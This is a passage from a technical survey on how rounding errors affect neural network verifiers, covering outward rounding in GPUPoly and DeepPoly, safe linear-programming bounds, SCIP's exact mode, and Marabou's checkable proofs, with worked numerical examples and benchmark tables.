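ReluVal, the interval-based verifier of Wang and colleagues, tracks linear expressions wherever it can. In their example, two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and ReluVal simplifies the difference to x + 2y.

The coefficients in this example are small whole numbers, so they need no rounding, but coefficients computed from trained weights do. On the three-digit computer, passing x through weights of 0.333 and 0.667 gives a coefficient of 0.222111, which rounds to 0.222. If x can reach 1,000, the computed upper bound is 222, but the true value can be 222.111. Rounding the last multiplication upward doesn't help, because the error is already in the coefficient and 0.222 × 1,000 is exactly 222.

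This is one of the two gaps that Zombori and colleagues found in ReluVal's code. The other is that ReluVal widens its intervals by a fixed constant. Suppose the constant were 10⁻⁶. In binary32, one rounding near 1 causes an error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the constant would cover about sixteen such errors. Near 1,000, one rounding can cause an error of 3 × 10⁻⁵, thirty times the constant. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 1,000 would also round back to 1,000, so the widening would have no effect.

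Szász and Bánhelyi describe two ways to protect the coefficients of affine forms from rounding errors. An affine form represents a neuron's value as x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + …, where each ε is an unknown between −1 and 1. The first method stores every coefficient as an outward-rounded interval, so 0.222111 becomes [0.222, 0.223], which contains the true value. The second keeps the rounded coefficient and adds a new term for the error. Because ε₁ is at most 1 in size, 0.222ε₁ + 0.000112ε₂ covers every value of 0.222111ε₁. Error terms take less storage than intervals, but each one adds another unknown to the expression.

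### DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly

Gagandeep Singh and colleagues built this protection into two widely used verifiers, DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019). DeepZ uses affine forms, and DeepPoly uses separate linear lower and upper bounds. According to the survey *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), both handle floating-point error with a method that Antoine Miné had developed for analysing ordinary programs.

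*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards that is designed to be sound in floating point. To bound a neuron, DeepPoly starts with its linear expression in the previous layer's neurons. It replaces each of those neurons with its own linear upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of the coefficient, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. GPUPoly stores every coefficient as an interval and rounds the ends outward at each step, which turns one linear bound into a family of bounds that includes the exact one.

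Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculation. GPUPoly also allows for rounding in the deployed network. According to Murray, who read the code, whenever GPUPoly multiplies two numbers, it moves the result one representable step down for the lower bound and one step up for the upper bound, then adds it to the outward-rounded sum.

The extra step fixes the earlier example, in which a neuron computes 2⁵⁴p + 1 − 2⁵⁴q, where p and q both equal an input x between 1 and 2. An ordinary symbolic method cancels the large terms and returns exactly 1, although the binary64 program computes 0. GPUPoly widens each large coefficient by one floating-point step in each direction, 2 down and 4 up, so the two no longer cancel exactly. The coefficient of x then lies between −6 and 6, and the neuron's bounds are roughly −11 and 13, which contain both 0 and 1.

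Müller and colleagues claim that the result covers every rounding mode and every order of addition. Murray accepts the claim about order without testing it, but the rule of allowing one step per product appears too weak for long sums. Suppose a neuron adds 2⁵³ and four 1s in binary64. A program that starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2⁵³. If GPUPoly adds the 1s first, it gets a lower bound slightly less than 4. It then adds 2⁵³ − 1 and rounds down to 2⁵³ + 2, which is above the program's result. The allowance can't cover an error that grows with the number of additions. This example supports Szász and colleagues' claim that existing verifiers don't guarantee the safety of deployed networks.

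Even where outward rounding works, it assumes a particular way of computing each layer. Jia and Rinard note that these methods account for programs that compute a neuron as a direct sum of products. They expect that the methods could extend to Winograd convolution, but nobody had studied how well that would work.

### A safe bound from an approximate solution

Outward rounding protects calculations that follow a fixed sequence of steps. A linear programming solver takes thousands of steps that depend on earlier results, and rounding each one outward would make the intervals too wide to be useful. In 2004, Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina proposed letting the solver run normally and correcting its answer afterwards.

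Suppose the verifier minimises a margin, written as a linear program:

minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and 0 ≤ x ≤ u.

The vector x contains the values of the inputs and neurons, and u contains their upper limits. (Shifting a variable makes its lower limit 0, and an equation can be written as two inequalities.) The solver also returns a vector y with a multiplier for each constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives a lower bound on the objective. At an exact optimum this bound equals the minimum, but the solver's y is only approximate.

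The correction works for any y without negative entries, so the verifier first replaces any slightly negative entry with 0. It then computes the residual r = c − Aᵀy. For every x that satisfies the constraints,

cᵀx = yᵀAx + rᵀx

 ≥ bᵀy + rᵀx, because y ≥ 0 and Ax ≥ b,

 ≥ bᵀy + Σⱼ min(0, rⱼ)uⱼ, because 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ.

The last line is the safe bound. A positive residual can't lower the objective, since xⱼ is at least 0. A negative residual lowers the objective by at most the residual's absolute value times uⱼ.

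The derivation doesn't depend on how the solver found y. Errors in presolve, scaling or pivoting can produce a poor y and therefore a weak bound, but the bound still holds. The verifier has to compute r from the original constraints, not the solver's rescaled ones, and round so that the final result can only be too low. This takes little work compared with solving the linear program. In *Verified Linear Programming*, Keil gives a count of about n² operations when every variable has finite limits.

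In the toy network, for example, the output is −a − b, and the property is that the output stays above −5. If t = s + 4, which lies between 0 and 8, the linear bounds on the two ReLUs are a ≤ t/2 and b ≤ 4 − t/2. The exact multipliers are both 1, and with them these bounds give the earlier lower bound of −4 on the output.

Now suppose the solver returns the multipliers 0.999999 and 1.000001. The uncorrected bound is −4.000004. The residual for a is −10⁻⁶, and those for b and t are both +10⁻⁶, so only a needs correcting. Since a is at most 4, the safe bound is −4.000004 − 0.000004 = −4.000008, which rigorously proves the property despite the small errors in the multipliers.

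The residuals are the reduced costs that solvers allow to be slightly negative. In the earlier example of a false proof, the solver stopped at a margin of +2 × 10⁻⁷ although one variable had a reduced cost of −3 × 10⁻⁷ and could still increase by 1. The safe bound is 2 × 10⁻⁷ − 3 × 10⁻⁷ = −10⁻⁷, so the verifier no longer declares the network robust.

### Why the variables need tight limits

The correction multiplies each error by the variable's upper limit. Suppose bᵀy = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and there is one negative residual, −10⁻⁹, for a variable with an upper limit of 10⁶. The safe bound is

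5 × 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = −5 × 10⁻⁴.

The verdict changes from "robust" to "not proven", though the network may still be robust. If the verifier can reduce the upper limit to 10, the correction is only 10⁻⁸ and the proof succeeds.

If a variable has no upper limit and its residual is negative, the safe bound is minus infinity. Steffy and Wolter, in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, found that 31 of their 59 test problems lacked a limit on at least one variable. Their alternative moves y so that it satisfies the required conditions exactly. This method suited 57 of the 59 problems but needs some exact arithmetic.

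Missing limits are not usually a problem in neural network verification, because the input region is bounded and interval arithmetic can bound every neuron from it. Those limits can still be enormous in a deep network, as the earlier nine-layer example showed, so tight limits help here for the same reason that they help with whole-number tolerances.

The limits must also be correct, like the bounds in MIPVerify's encoding, and so must the constraints. For a ReLU with an input s between −2 and 1, the usual linear upper bound is (s + 2)/3. Neither 1/3 nor 2/3 has an exact binary form. If the verifier rounds both down, the line passes just below the true output at s = 1, and the constraints exclude a value that the network can produce. The verifier must therefore round outward both when it writes the linear program and when it corrects the answer.

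The formula itself can also be wrong. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima of Linear Programs*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in the 2004 paper's formulas for constraints with both a lower and an upper limit. They noticed the errors because their own optimisation program kept producing contradictions. On a small investment problem with a minimum of about 14,667, the faulty formula gave a lower bound of −30,333, which is valid but too loose to be useful. When they reversed the sign of the objective, the minimum was −18,000 and the formula gave a lower bound of −3,023, which is invalid because it is above the minimum.

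The corrected formula gave 14,526 and −18,963. Both are valid bounds, but the second is about 5% too low. A safe bound can be this loose when the solver's multipliers are inaccurate. Guilbeau and colleagues list more than thirty publications that cite the 2004 paper, none of which had reported the mistake. They recommend computing the bound directly in interval arithmetic, which is simpler and gives a tighter result.

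### Correcting every branch

A branch-and-bound verifier can apply the correction at every node and discard a node only if the safe bound on the margin is positive. Otherwise it keeps splitting, which usually helps because fixing a ReLU tightens the limits on other variables and makes the correction smaller. Once a ReLU is fixed as inactive, for instance, its output has an upper limit of 0 and adds nothing to the correction. If the verifier has fixed every ReLU and the safe bound is still not positive, it can return "unknown" or solve that node's linear program exactly.

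The same formula can check a claim that a node has no solution. The verifier sets c to 0, which makes the objective 0 at every point. If the safe bound is positive, no feasible point exists, because its objective value of 0 would be below the bound. Suppose the solver's multipliers give bᵀy = 10⁻¹², with one residual of −10⁻¹⁵ for a variable that can reach 10,000. The safe bound is then 10⁻¹² − 10⁻¹¹, which is negative, so the verifier has to keep the node. This check catches the most dangerous solver error described earlier, the loss of a branch that could contain a violation of any size.

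MILP solvers also add cuts, which are extra inequalities meant to exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. Rounding a coefficient can make a cut slightly too strong, so that it removes a real counterexample. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) defines a method for generating cuts as safe if it is guaranteed to keep every feasible solution. Neumaier and Shcherbina used outward rounding to make one common type of cut safe.

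These corrections are easy to add to a verifier that manages its own search and calls a solver for each linear program. MIPVerify can't add them as easily because it gives the entire problem to a MILP solver. The final answer depends on every node the solver discarded, and correcting the final number doesn't check those decisions. The solver itself would have to use safe bounds.

In *Does the Gurobi MIP Solver use safe bounds?*, a post on Gurobi's support forum, Renan reported that the solver ignored columns with reduced costs below 10⁻⁹ in absolute value, and asked whether it could discard a node incorrectly as a result. The company replied more than three years ago that Gurobi can't guarantee complete correctness on numerically difficult models. It recommended stricter tolerances and a better-scaled model.

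Some research solvers include these safeguards. *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming* combines safe floating-point bounds with exact arithmetic. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver* (2024) uses safe rounding to add two standard techniques to an exact solver, improving its performance by 23% on a large collection of test problems. In 2021, however, Jia and Rinard wrote that nobody had applied exact or conservative MILP solvers to neural networks, and that the solvers' performance was limited.

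### What current verifiers claim

Few verifiers claim to handle rounding, and their claims differ in scope:

| Verifier | Treatment of rounding | Object of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ, DeepPoly | Miné's method | Floating-point arithmetic |
| GPUPoly | Interval coefficients, plus a step for each product | The deployed network, in any order of addition |
| PyRAT | Outward rounding, on CPUs only | The real-valued network |
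| JET | Outward-rounded intervals | Every computed value |
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NNV | None, according to Murray | The real-valued network |

The most careful claim appears in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which defines the network by its real-number operations and guarantees an interval that contains each exact result. This guarantee does not extend to the deployed program. Users can also turn off the protection against rounding errors for speed, so the soundness of a PyRAT result depends on the settings used.

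The last row is based on Murray's survey of related work, not on the tools' documentation. It is consistent with what other researchers have reported, for example that nnenum uses ordinary rounding by design. Marabou's checkable proofs are a separate safeguard.

A claim may also cover only part of a tool, as with RefinePoly and its 33 false proofs.

### The cost in time and lost proofs

Müller and colleagues report that sound arithmetic doubles GPUPoly's memory use and more than doubles its number of floating-point operations. It also rules out the standard matrix libraries, so they had to write their own multiplication routine. GPUPoly is still fast and can compete with an unsound verifier. On one MNIST network with 48,000 neurons, it proved robustness for 8,809 of 9,703 correctly classified images, with a median time of 0.54 milliseconds. CROWN-IBP, which has no protection against rounding,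 took 0.22 milliseconds and proved 5,312. GPUPoly's bounds are tighter for reasons unrelated to rounding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sound arithmetic.

Murray measured how many proofs GPUPoly loses by allowing for rounding, on five networks with eight to twelve hidden layers. It lost none in binary64, where the version with full protection gave the same verdict on every test image as a version with no allowance for the network's rounding.

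The results in binary32 were very different. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust:

| Test set | No allowance for the network's rounding | Binary32 allowance, binary64 analysis | Everything in binary32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
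| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

(Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.)

The last column shows GPUPoly's own binary32 mode, which proves almost nothing on four of the five networks. The middle column shows a version that Murray modified to separate the effect of the network's rounding from that of the verifier's. It calculates in binary64 but widens each product by the error a binary32 network could make. On Fashion MNIST, that widening alone removes about two thirds of the proofs, and the verifier's own binary32 rounding removes nearly all the rest. Covering all of a binary32 network's rounding would remove somewhat more proofs than the middle column shows, because the modified version doesn't fully account for rounding in the additions.

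The losses are large because GPUPoly widens every product, and the next layer's weights then multiply the extra width. Murray's certifier instead computes one allowance for the whole network and subtracts it from the final margin. In its standard mode, requiring binary32 soundness lowered the share of images it certified by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points on four of the networks and by 19 points on CIFAR10, from 35.95% to 16.96%. The certifier took 2 to 8 milliseconds per image on a laptop's CPU, compared with 92 to 547 for the modified GPUPoly on a graphics card. However, all five networks were trained for certifiers like Murray's, so GPUPoly might lose fewer proofs on networks trained for it.

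A user who cares only about the real-valued network can run the analysis in binary64 and lose almost no proofs to rounding, at least on networks like these. The binary64 bounds may not hold for a network deployed in binary32, where rounding errors are larger. In binary16, neither GPUPoly nor Murray's certifier could prove any image robust.

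## Exact rational solving and independently checked proofs

Outward rounding and safe bounds make a verifier's rounding errors harmless. A stricter remedy is to avoid rounding errors entirely. This is possible because every floating-point number is an exact fraction. A weight of 0.1 in binary32 is stored as 13421773/2²⁷, or about 0.1000000015, and the real-valued network has exactly that weight. If the limits on the inputs are also fractions, so is every number in the query. The simplex method only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, so its results are fractions too. A solver can therefore decide the query with every tolerance set to zero.

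### Why exact fractions are slow

An exact fraction gets longer as a calculation proceeds, while a binary64 number always takes up 64 bits. For example, multiplying two weights with denominators of 2²⁷ gives a denominator of 2⁵⁴. If every weight in an ACAS Xu network had a denominator of 2²⁷, running the network on whole-number inputs would give outputs with denominators of up to 2¹⁸⁹, which a computer handles easily.

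Division is a bigger problem, and every pivot requires it. Dividing by the weight above puts 13,421,773 in the denominator. Adding a fraction with an unrelated denominator of the same length roughly doubles the denominator's length, and further additions can lengthen it again. For n equations with whole-number coefficients of up to 24 bits, a standard bound on the length of the solution's numerators and denominators is about 24n + (n/2)log₂n bits. With n = 300, the number of ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network, that is about 8,400 bits, or 2,500 decimal digits. Most solutions are much shorter in practice, but processors have no instructions for arithmetic on such fractions, so software has to process them piece by piece and keep cancelling common factors.

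### Finding the answer in floating point and confirming it exactly

Most of this exact work is avoidable because a linear program's answer depends only on the corner where the solver stops, and a list of the variables at their bounds identifies that corner. A hybrid solver therefore runs the whole search in floating point and keeps only the list. It then solves that corner's equations exactly and checks every bound and reduced cost without a tolerance. If every check passes, the corner is exactly optimal, regardless of rounding errors in the search. If any check fails, the solver continues from that corner in exact arithmetic or repeats the search with more digits.

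The earlier example of a bad pivot shows the difference. The equations were 10⁻²⁰u + v = 1 and u + v = 2, and binary64 gave u = 0 and v = 1. Putting these values into the second equation gives 1 = 2, so the exact check exposes the error immediately. Solving the same two equations in fractions gives

u = 10²⁰/(10²⁰ − 1) and v = (10²⁰ − 2)/(10²⁰ − 1).

Iterative refinement can solve even the final system without using exact arithmetic throughout. Suppose a three-digit calculator solves 3x = 1 and gets 0.333. The exact error in the equation is 1 − 3 × 0.333 = 0.001. Solving 3d = 0.001 on the same calculator gives a correction of 0.000333, so x becomes 0.333333. Each round adds three correct digits, and after enough rounds 1/3 is the only fraction with a small denominator that fits.

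### SCIP's exact mode

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact mode for mixed-integer problems that is now in SCIP's regular release. This mode reads all coefficients as fractions and runs presolve in exact arithmetic. At each node it still solves the relaxation in floating point and usually corrects the result to a safe bound. It calls an exact LP solver when that correction fails or when a small error could matter, for example when a bound is close to the pruning threshold or all variables in a solution are close to whole numbers.

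SCIP also repairs approximate solutions by rounding the integer variables, fixing them at those values, and solving exactly for the remaining variables. This would remove the earlier false counterexample on the toy network, where a switch variable of 10⁻⁶ let an inactive ReLU output 1. Rounding that variable to 0 forces the ReLU's output to 0.

Hojny and colleagues tested the exact mode on MIPLIB 2017, a general collection of MILPs, with a two-hour limit. They compared it with SCIP's default settings and with a reduced floating-point version that omits the features the exact mode lacks.

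| Version | Cases solved | Exact mode's slowdown, cases that any version solved | Exact mode's slowdown, cases that all versions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | | |
| Floating point, reduced | 235 | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Floating point, default | 342 | 10.8 times | 6.8 times |

So exactness itself slows solving by a factor of three or four, and the rest of the slowdown comes from features that nobody has made exact yet. The exact mode also explored more than twice as many nodes as the reduced version, partly because it has to completely close the gap between its best solution and its lower bound. A verifier needs only the sign of the margin, so it could stop as soon as the lower bound is positive, which should avoid some of that work.

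These numbers are a poor guide to neural network verification, though. Hojny and colleagues warn that the slowdown can be vastly greater or smaller on individual problems. A verifier's query has long rows of arbitrary-looking weights, the kind of data that makes the numerators and denominators of fractions grow longer.

### Jia and Rinard's three obstacles

In 2021, before this release, Jia and Rinard considered exact MILP solving as a fix for complete verifiers and named three obstacles.

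**Running time.** They noted that nobody had studied how efficiently an exact solver could handle a neural network's computations, and expected the answer to be disappointing. SCIP's exact mode makes the outlook less discouraging. A tenfold slowdown might be acceptable on a network of a few hundred ReLUs that the floating-point solver handles in a minute, though someone would have to measure the slowdown on such networks. The exact mode doesn't help on larger networks where the floating-point solver already runs out of time, and Zombori's 2025 thesis still cites complexity as the reason exact solvers can't handle networks of practical size.

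Jia and Rinard wrote that the arithmetic a verifier does before it calls the solver, such as computing the ReLUs' bounds, must be exact too, and that existing verifiers had not attempted this. The bounds only need to be valid, so rounding them outward is enough, but the coefficients do have to be exact. SCIP can now read exact coefficients, but the verifier still has to write them. If it writes the binary32 weight nearest 0.1 as "0.1", the solver will read exactly 1/10 and give a correct answer for a slightly different network. The file has to contain 13421773/2²⁷ or all 27 decimal places, 0.100000001490116119384765625. Exact preparation now seems to be a matter of careful programming.

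A proof about the real-valued network may not cover a deployed program that rounds. It does hold if the network is run in exact arithmetic, but Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered this. That obstacle remains, and a faster solver would not remove it. The main exception is networks that use only integer arithmetic.

### A certificate for a small query

An exact solver can also have ordinary bugs. Hojny and colleagues consider it currently impossible to formally verify a program as complex as SCIP. The alternative is to leave the solver unverified and require it to output a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

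If a single ReLU, y = max(0, x), has x ≤ 1, then y cannot be 1.5 or more. The proof splits into two cases.

If the ReLU is active, y equals x. The constraints are

y − x = 0

x ≤ 1

−y ≤ −1.5

Adding them up cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. If the ReLU is inactive, y = 0, and adding this to −y ≤ −1.5 leaves 0 ≤ −1.5, which is also false. One of the two cases must apply, so no violation exists.

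The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers for the constraints in each case, called Farkas coefficients, which here are all 1. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such a contradiction exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Multipliers for equations can have either sign, but those for inequalities can't be negative, because a negative multiplier would reverse the inequality. The certificate is a proof tree, with a split at each branching point and a contradiction at each leaf.

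The checker doesn't care how the solver found the multipliers, so slightly wrong ones often work. Suppose rounding had produced 0.999, 1 and 1.001 in the active case. The sum is then

0.001x − 0.002y ≤ −0.5015.

The variables no longer cancel. But if the query also includes the bounds x ≥ −1 and y ≤ 2, the left side can't go below −0.005, so this is still a contradiction.

Now change the question to whether y can be at least 1.000001. The answer is still no, but the same multipliers give a right side of about −0.001, and the left side can reach −0.005. There is no contradiction any more, and the check fails even though the verdict is correct. A failed check therefore shows only that the proof is bad. (The exact multipliers still work, and give 0 ≤ −0.000001.)

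### Certificates for mixed-integer solvers

SCIP can write certificates for MILPs in a format called VIPR, which allows three kinds of step. The first is adding up constraints with multipliers, as above. The second is rounding, so if a sum of integer variables with integer coefficients is at most 3.7, it is at most 3. The third is joining cases, so a bound that holds both for z ≤ 0 and for z ≥ 1 holds for every integer z. These steps are enough to justify a branch-and-bound search, including the cuts that SCIP's exact mode uses.

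*A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* found that writing certificates increased solving time by 101.2% on a set of easier problems and by 51.4% on a set of numerically difficult ones. Users can check the certificates with either an ordinary C++ program or one that its developers have formally verified in the proof assistant HOL4.

SCIP 10's certificate covers the search on the presolved problem, but not presolve itself. SCIP separately checks that the final solution satisfies the original constraints, which helps confirm a counterexample but not an UNSAT answer. Another method can certify presolve for problems with only 0–1 variables and whole-number data, but a network's neurons take continuous values. Anyone who wants a certificate for the verifier's original MILP would therefore have to turn presolve off, which slows the search.

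### How Marabou builds a proof

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. Marabou's search already had the shape of a proof tree, since it splits on ReLUs and every branch of an UNSAT search ends in a contradiction, but the search lacked the multipliers.

Since pivots only scale and add equations, Marabou can keep, for every variable, a record of how its current lower and upper bounds follow from the original equations. Their worked example contains the equations

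(1) x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0

(2) −b₂ − 2f₁ = 0

(4) b₁ − f₁ = 0

with x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and b₂ ≥ 0. Equation 1 gives b₁ ≥ 1, and equation 4 then gives f₁ ≥ 1. From this, equation 2 gives b₂ ≤ −2, which contradicts b₂ ≥ 0. While it derives these bounds, Marabou updates the multipliers behind them, and it ends up with −2 for equation 1, 1 for equation 2 and −2 for equation 4. Adding the equations with those multipliers gives

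−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0.

The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can't be 0. The checker needs only this last calculation. Storing one record per bound also keeps memory use manageable, since a search can tighten bounds many thousands of times and most of those steps don't end up mattering.

Some bounds depend on the shape of the ReLU as well as the equations. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma, with the multipliers for the starting bound and the name of the rule it used. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

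To check a proof, the program walks through the tree without having to choose pivots or divide. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the active and inactive cases of a ReLU in the query. It also checks every lemma and, at each leaf, adds up the equations and confirms the contradiction.

### How many proofs failed

Isac and colleagues ran this on four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and its proofs together had more than 1.46 million leaves. The check failed on 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. Because every leaf must pass for an UNSAT answer to be proved, these failures left 16 of the 113 proofs incomplete. Most of the 16 had only a few failed leaves. One had many, and Isac and colleagues suspect that its equations were numerically difficult to begin with.

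They then gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, a satisfiability solver that uses sound arithmetic. It confirmed that all of them were UNSAT, taking less than 20 seconds for each. So the verdicts were right even though the multipliers were wrong, as in the example with 1.000001. cvc5's predecessor, CVC4, had solved none of the queries in Katz and colleagues' comparison, but there it had to search the whole problem. At a leaf, the search has already fixed many of the ReLUs, so the remaining problem is far easier. It therefore makes sense to use floating point for the search and an exact solver to repair the few leaves that fail.

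Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the query. However, Isac and colleagues had switched off the bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs, and the 5.7% may not include the resulting slowdown. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still describes proof production as compatible with only some of the tool's features.

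The 77 failures don't measure how many proofs would fail an exact check, because the original checker, a C++ program, also computes in floating point. Its arithmetic is much simpler than Marabou's, so its errors should be small, but it could in principle accept a leaf whose contradiction is only a rounding error.

### A checker with proofs about itself

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a checker that computes exactly. They used Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, so they could run the checker and prove theorems about the same code. They proved that if the checker accepts a leaf, the constraints there have no solution. They also proved that the active and inactive cases of a ReLU together cover every possibility, and that each of Marabou's eight rules for ReLU lemmas is valid. They left it to future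 work to combine these results into a single theorem that the checker never accepts a false proof.

Their test used 90 UNSAT queries about a network that steers a small robot. Both checkers accepted all 90 proofs, so none failed the exact check. This is reassuring but not very informative, because the queries were easy and Marabou solved them in about a second. Checking the ACAS Xu proofs would be more informative, especially the one with many bad leaves.

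That test is hard because the Imandra checker is slow. It took about 106 seconds on average, some 2,000 times longer than the C++ checker, which took about 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the difference comes from their data structures, which they chose to make theorems easy to prove, and that faster ones would help. If so, exact arithmetic causes only part of the slowdown.

### Making proofs shorter

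Proofs of this kind can be very large because their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes could be exponential in the number of neurons. This problem probably can't be avoided in general. A certificate for SAT is just an input, but Isac and colleagues point out that finding similarly short certificates for every UNSAT answer would prove NP = coNP, which most researchers expect to be false.

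Individual proofs can still contain many unnecessary lemmas. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace the contradiction at each leaf back to the lemmas it used, so Marabou can delete the others. Marabou can often delete more, because many contradictions would hold without some of the lemmas they used. In one example, the sum at a leaf is at most −2, using a lemma that lowered one variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. With the old limit, the sum is at most −1, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need the lemma.

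The table shows averages with both steps. A proof vector is one set of multipliers, for a leaf or a lemma.

| Benchmark | Proof vectors, before → after | Verification time (seconds) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 7.8 |
| Control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 14 → 2.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
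| Maxpool and leaky ReLU | 55,343 → 34,853 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

Memory is an even bigger constraint than time. With 16 GB, the original version of proof production ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Deleting unused lemmas prevented all of these failures and raised the number of UNSAT answers with a proof from 82 to 107. The remaining 29 queries hit the five-hour limit. The digit classifier, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, is one of the larger networks on which this version of Marabou works reasonably well.

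Shortening a proof may make it more vulnerable to rounding errors, because the margin in a contradiction also absorbs those errors, as in the example with 0.999 and 1.001. A leaf whose sum is at most −1 has enough margin to be safe, but the method can bring a sum much closer to zero, where a proof is more likely to fail an exact check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues used the C++ checker, so their results don't show whether this happens in practice.

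*PICID* (2025) handles failing leaves more openly. Marabou tests each set of multipliers before writing it into the proof. If the test fails, Marabou marks that case as "delegated". A numerically stable solver can then either supply a correct proof or show that Marabou made a mistake. The rest of the proof uses Alethe, a general format for proofs from satisfiability solvers, so checking no longer depends on a program written specifically for Marabou. A proof with delegated cases is incomplete until another solver has settled them.

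### What a user still has to trust

With a checked proof, users don't have to trust the solver's search, which is by far the most complicated part. They still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network into constraints.

That step can go wrong without leaving a trace in the proof. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the question is whether y = max(0, x) can reach 0.8, which it does at x = 0.8. If the verifier has wrongly computed an upper bound of U = 0.5 for x, its MILP contains y ≤ 0.5z with z ≤ 1. Adding the constraints y ≤ 0.5z, z ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.8 with multipliers 1, 0.5 and 1 gives 0 ≤ −0.3. An exact checker will correctly accept this certificate, because the constraints have no solution, even though they don't describe the network. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) makes the same point about VIPR, where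 the check covers only the problem written in the certificate file.

Marabou's proofs also leave a gap, because its preprocessing runs before proof production starts. In the experiments of Isac and colleagues, the proofs therefore covered the preprocessed query rather than the original. On the network of Zombori and colleagues, a verifier that loses the crucial 1 to rounding during the search should produce a contradiction that fails an exact check. If it loses the 1 earlier, while computing bounds, the verdict can be false even though every leaf of the proof is correct.

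The most direct way to close the gap is for the checker to read the network file and the property, convert the weights to fractions, and build the constraints independently of the verifier. Any tighter bound would then need its own proof, like Marabou's lemmas. This would make proofs longer, and the checker would need a parser for network files, which is more code to trust. The proofs would still apply only to the real-valued network. To cover the deployed network, the constraints would have to describe the program's rounded or whole-number operations.

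## Verifying the floating-point or integer program itself

Szász and colleagues argue that the real-valued network is the wrong target for verification because nobody runs it. To verify the program that does run, a verifier can either prove a bound on its total rounding error and accept only margins larger than that bound, or model every bit the program computes. Developers can also make verification easier by deploying a network that uses only integers, because integer addition doesn't round.

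### A limit on the rounding error

Numerical analysts describe a single floating-point operation with the formula

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), where |d| ≤ u.

Here op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, fl(…) is the result the machine computes, and d is the relative error. With rounding to nearest, u is 2⁻⁵³ in binary64, 2⁻²⁴ in binary32 and 2⁻¹¹ in binary16.

A neuron adds up n products of the form wᵢxᵢ. Each product picks up one factor of (1 + d) from its multiplication and another from every addition it passes through. There are only n − 1 additions, so no product picks up more than n factors in any order of summation. If nu is below 1, the computed sum therefore differs from the exact one by at most

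gₙ × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|), where gₙ = nu/(1 − nu).

This limit grows with the number of terms, unlike GPUPoly's allowance of one step per product. In the earlier example of 2⁵³ plus four 1s, the limit is about 5, which is above the actual error of 4.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a neuron in the first layer adds 784 products. g₇₈₄ is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in binary32 and 0.62 in binary16. Suppose every product has size 0.01, half positive and half negative, so the exact sum is 0 and the absolute values add up to 7.84. The computed sum is then guaranteed to be within 0.0004 of zero in binary32, but only within 4.9 in binary16, which is too loose to be useful. Actual errors are usually much smaller because roundings in opposite directions partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case. Adding the bias introduces one more rounding.

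Each layer multiplies the errors from the previous layer by its weights and adds its own. A verifier can track these errors through the network to compute a bound E on the error in any output, for every input in the region. Two outputs can be off in opposite directions, so the computed margin can be up to 2E below the real one. A proof about the real-valued network therefore carries over to the deployed one if the verified margin exceeds 2E everywhere in the region. The safety margins discussed earlier lacked this proven allowance.

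The formula for a single operation leaves out several things:

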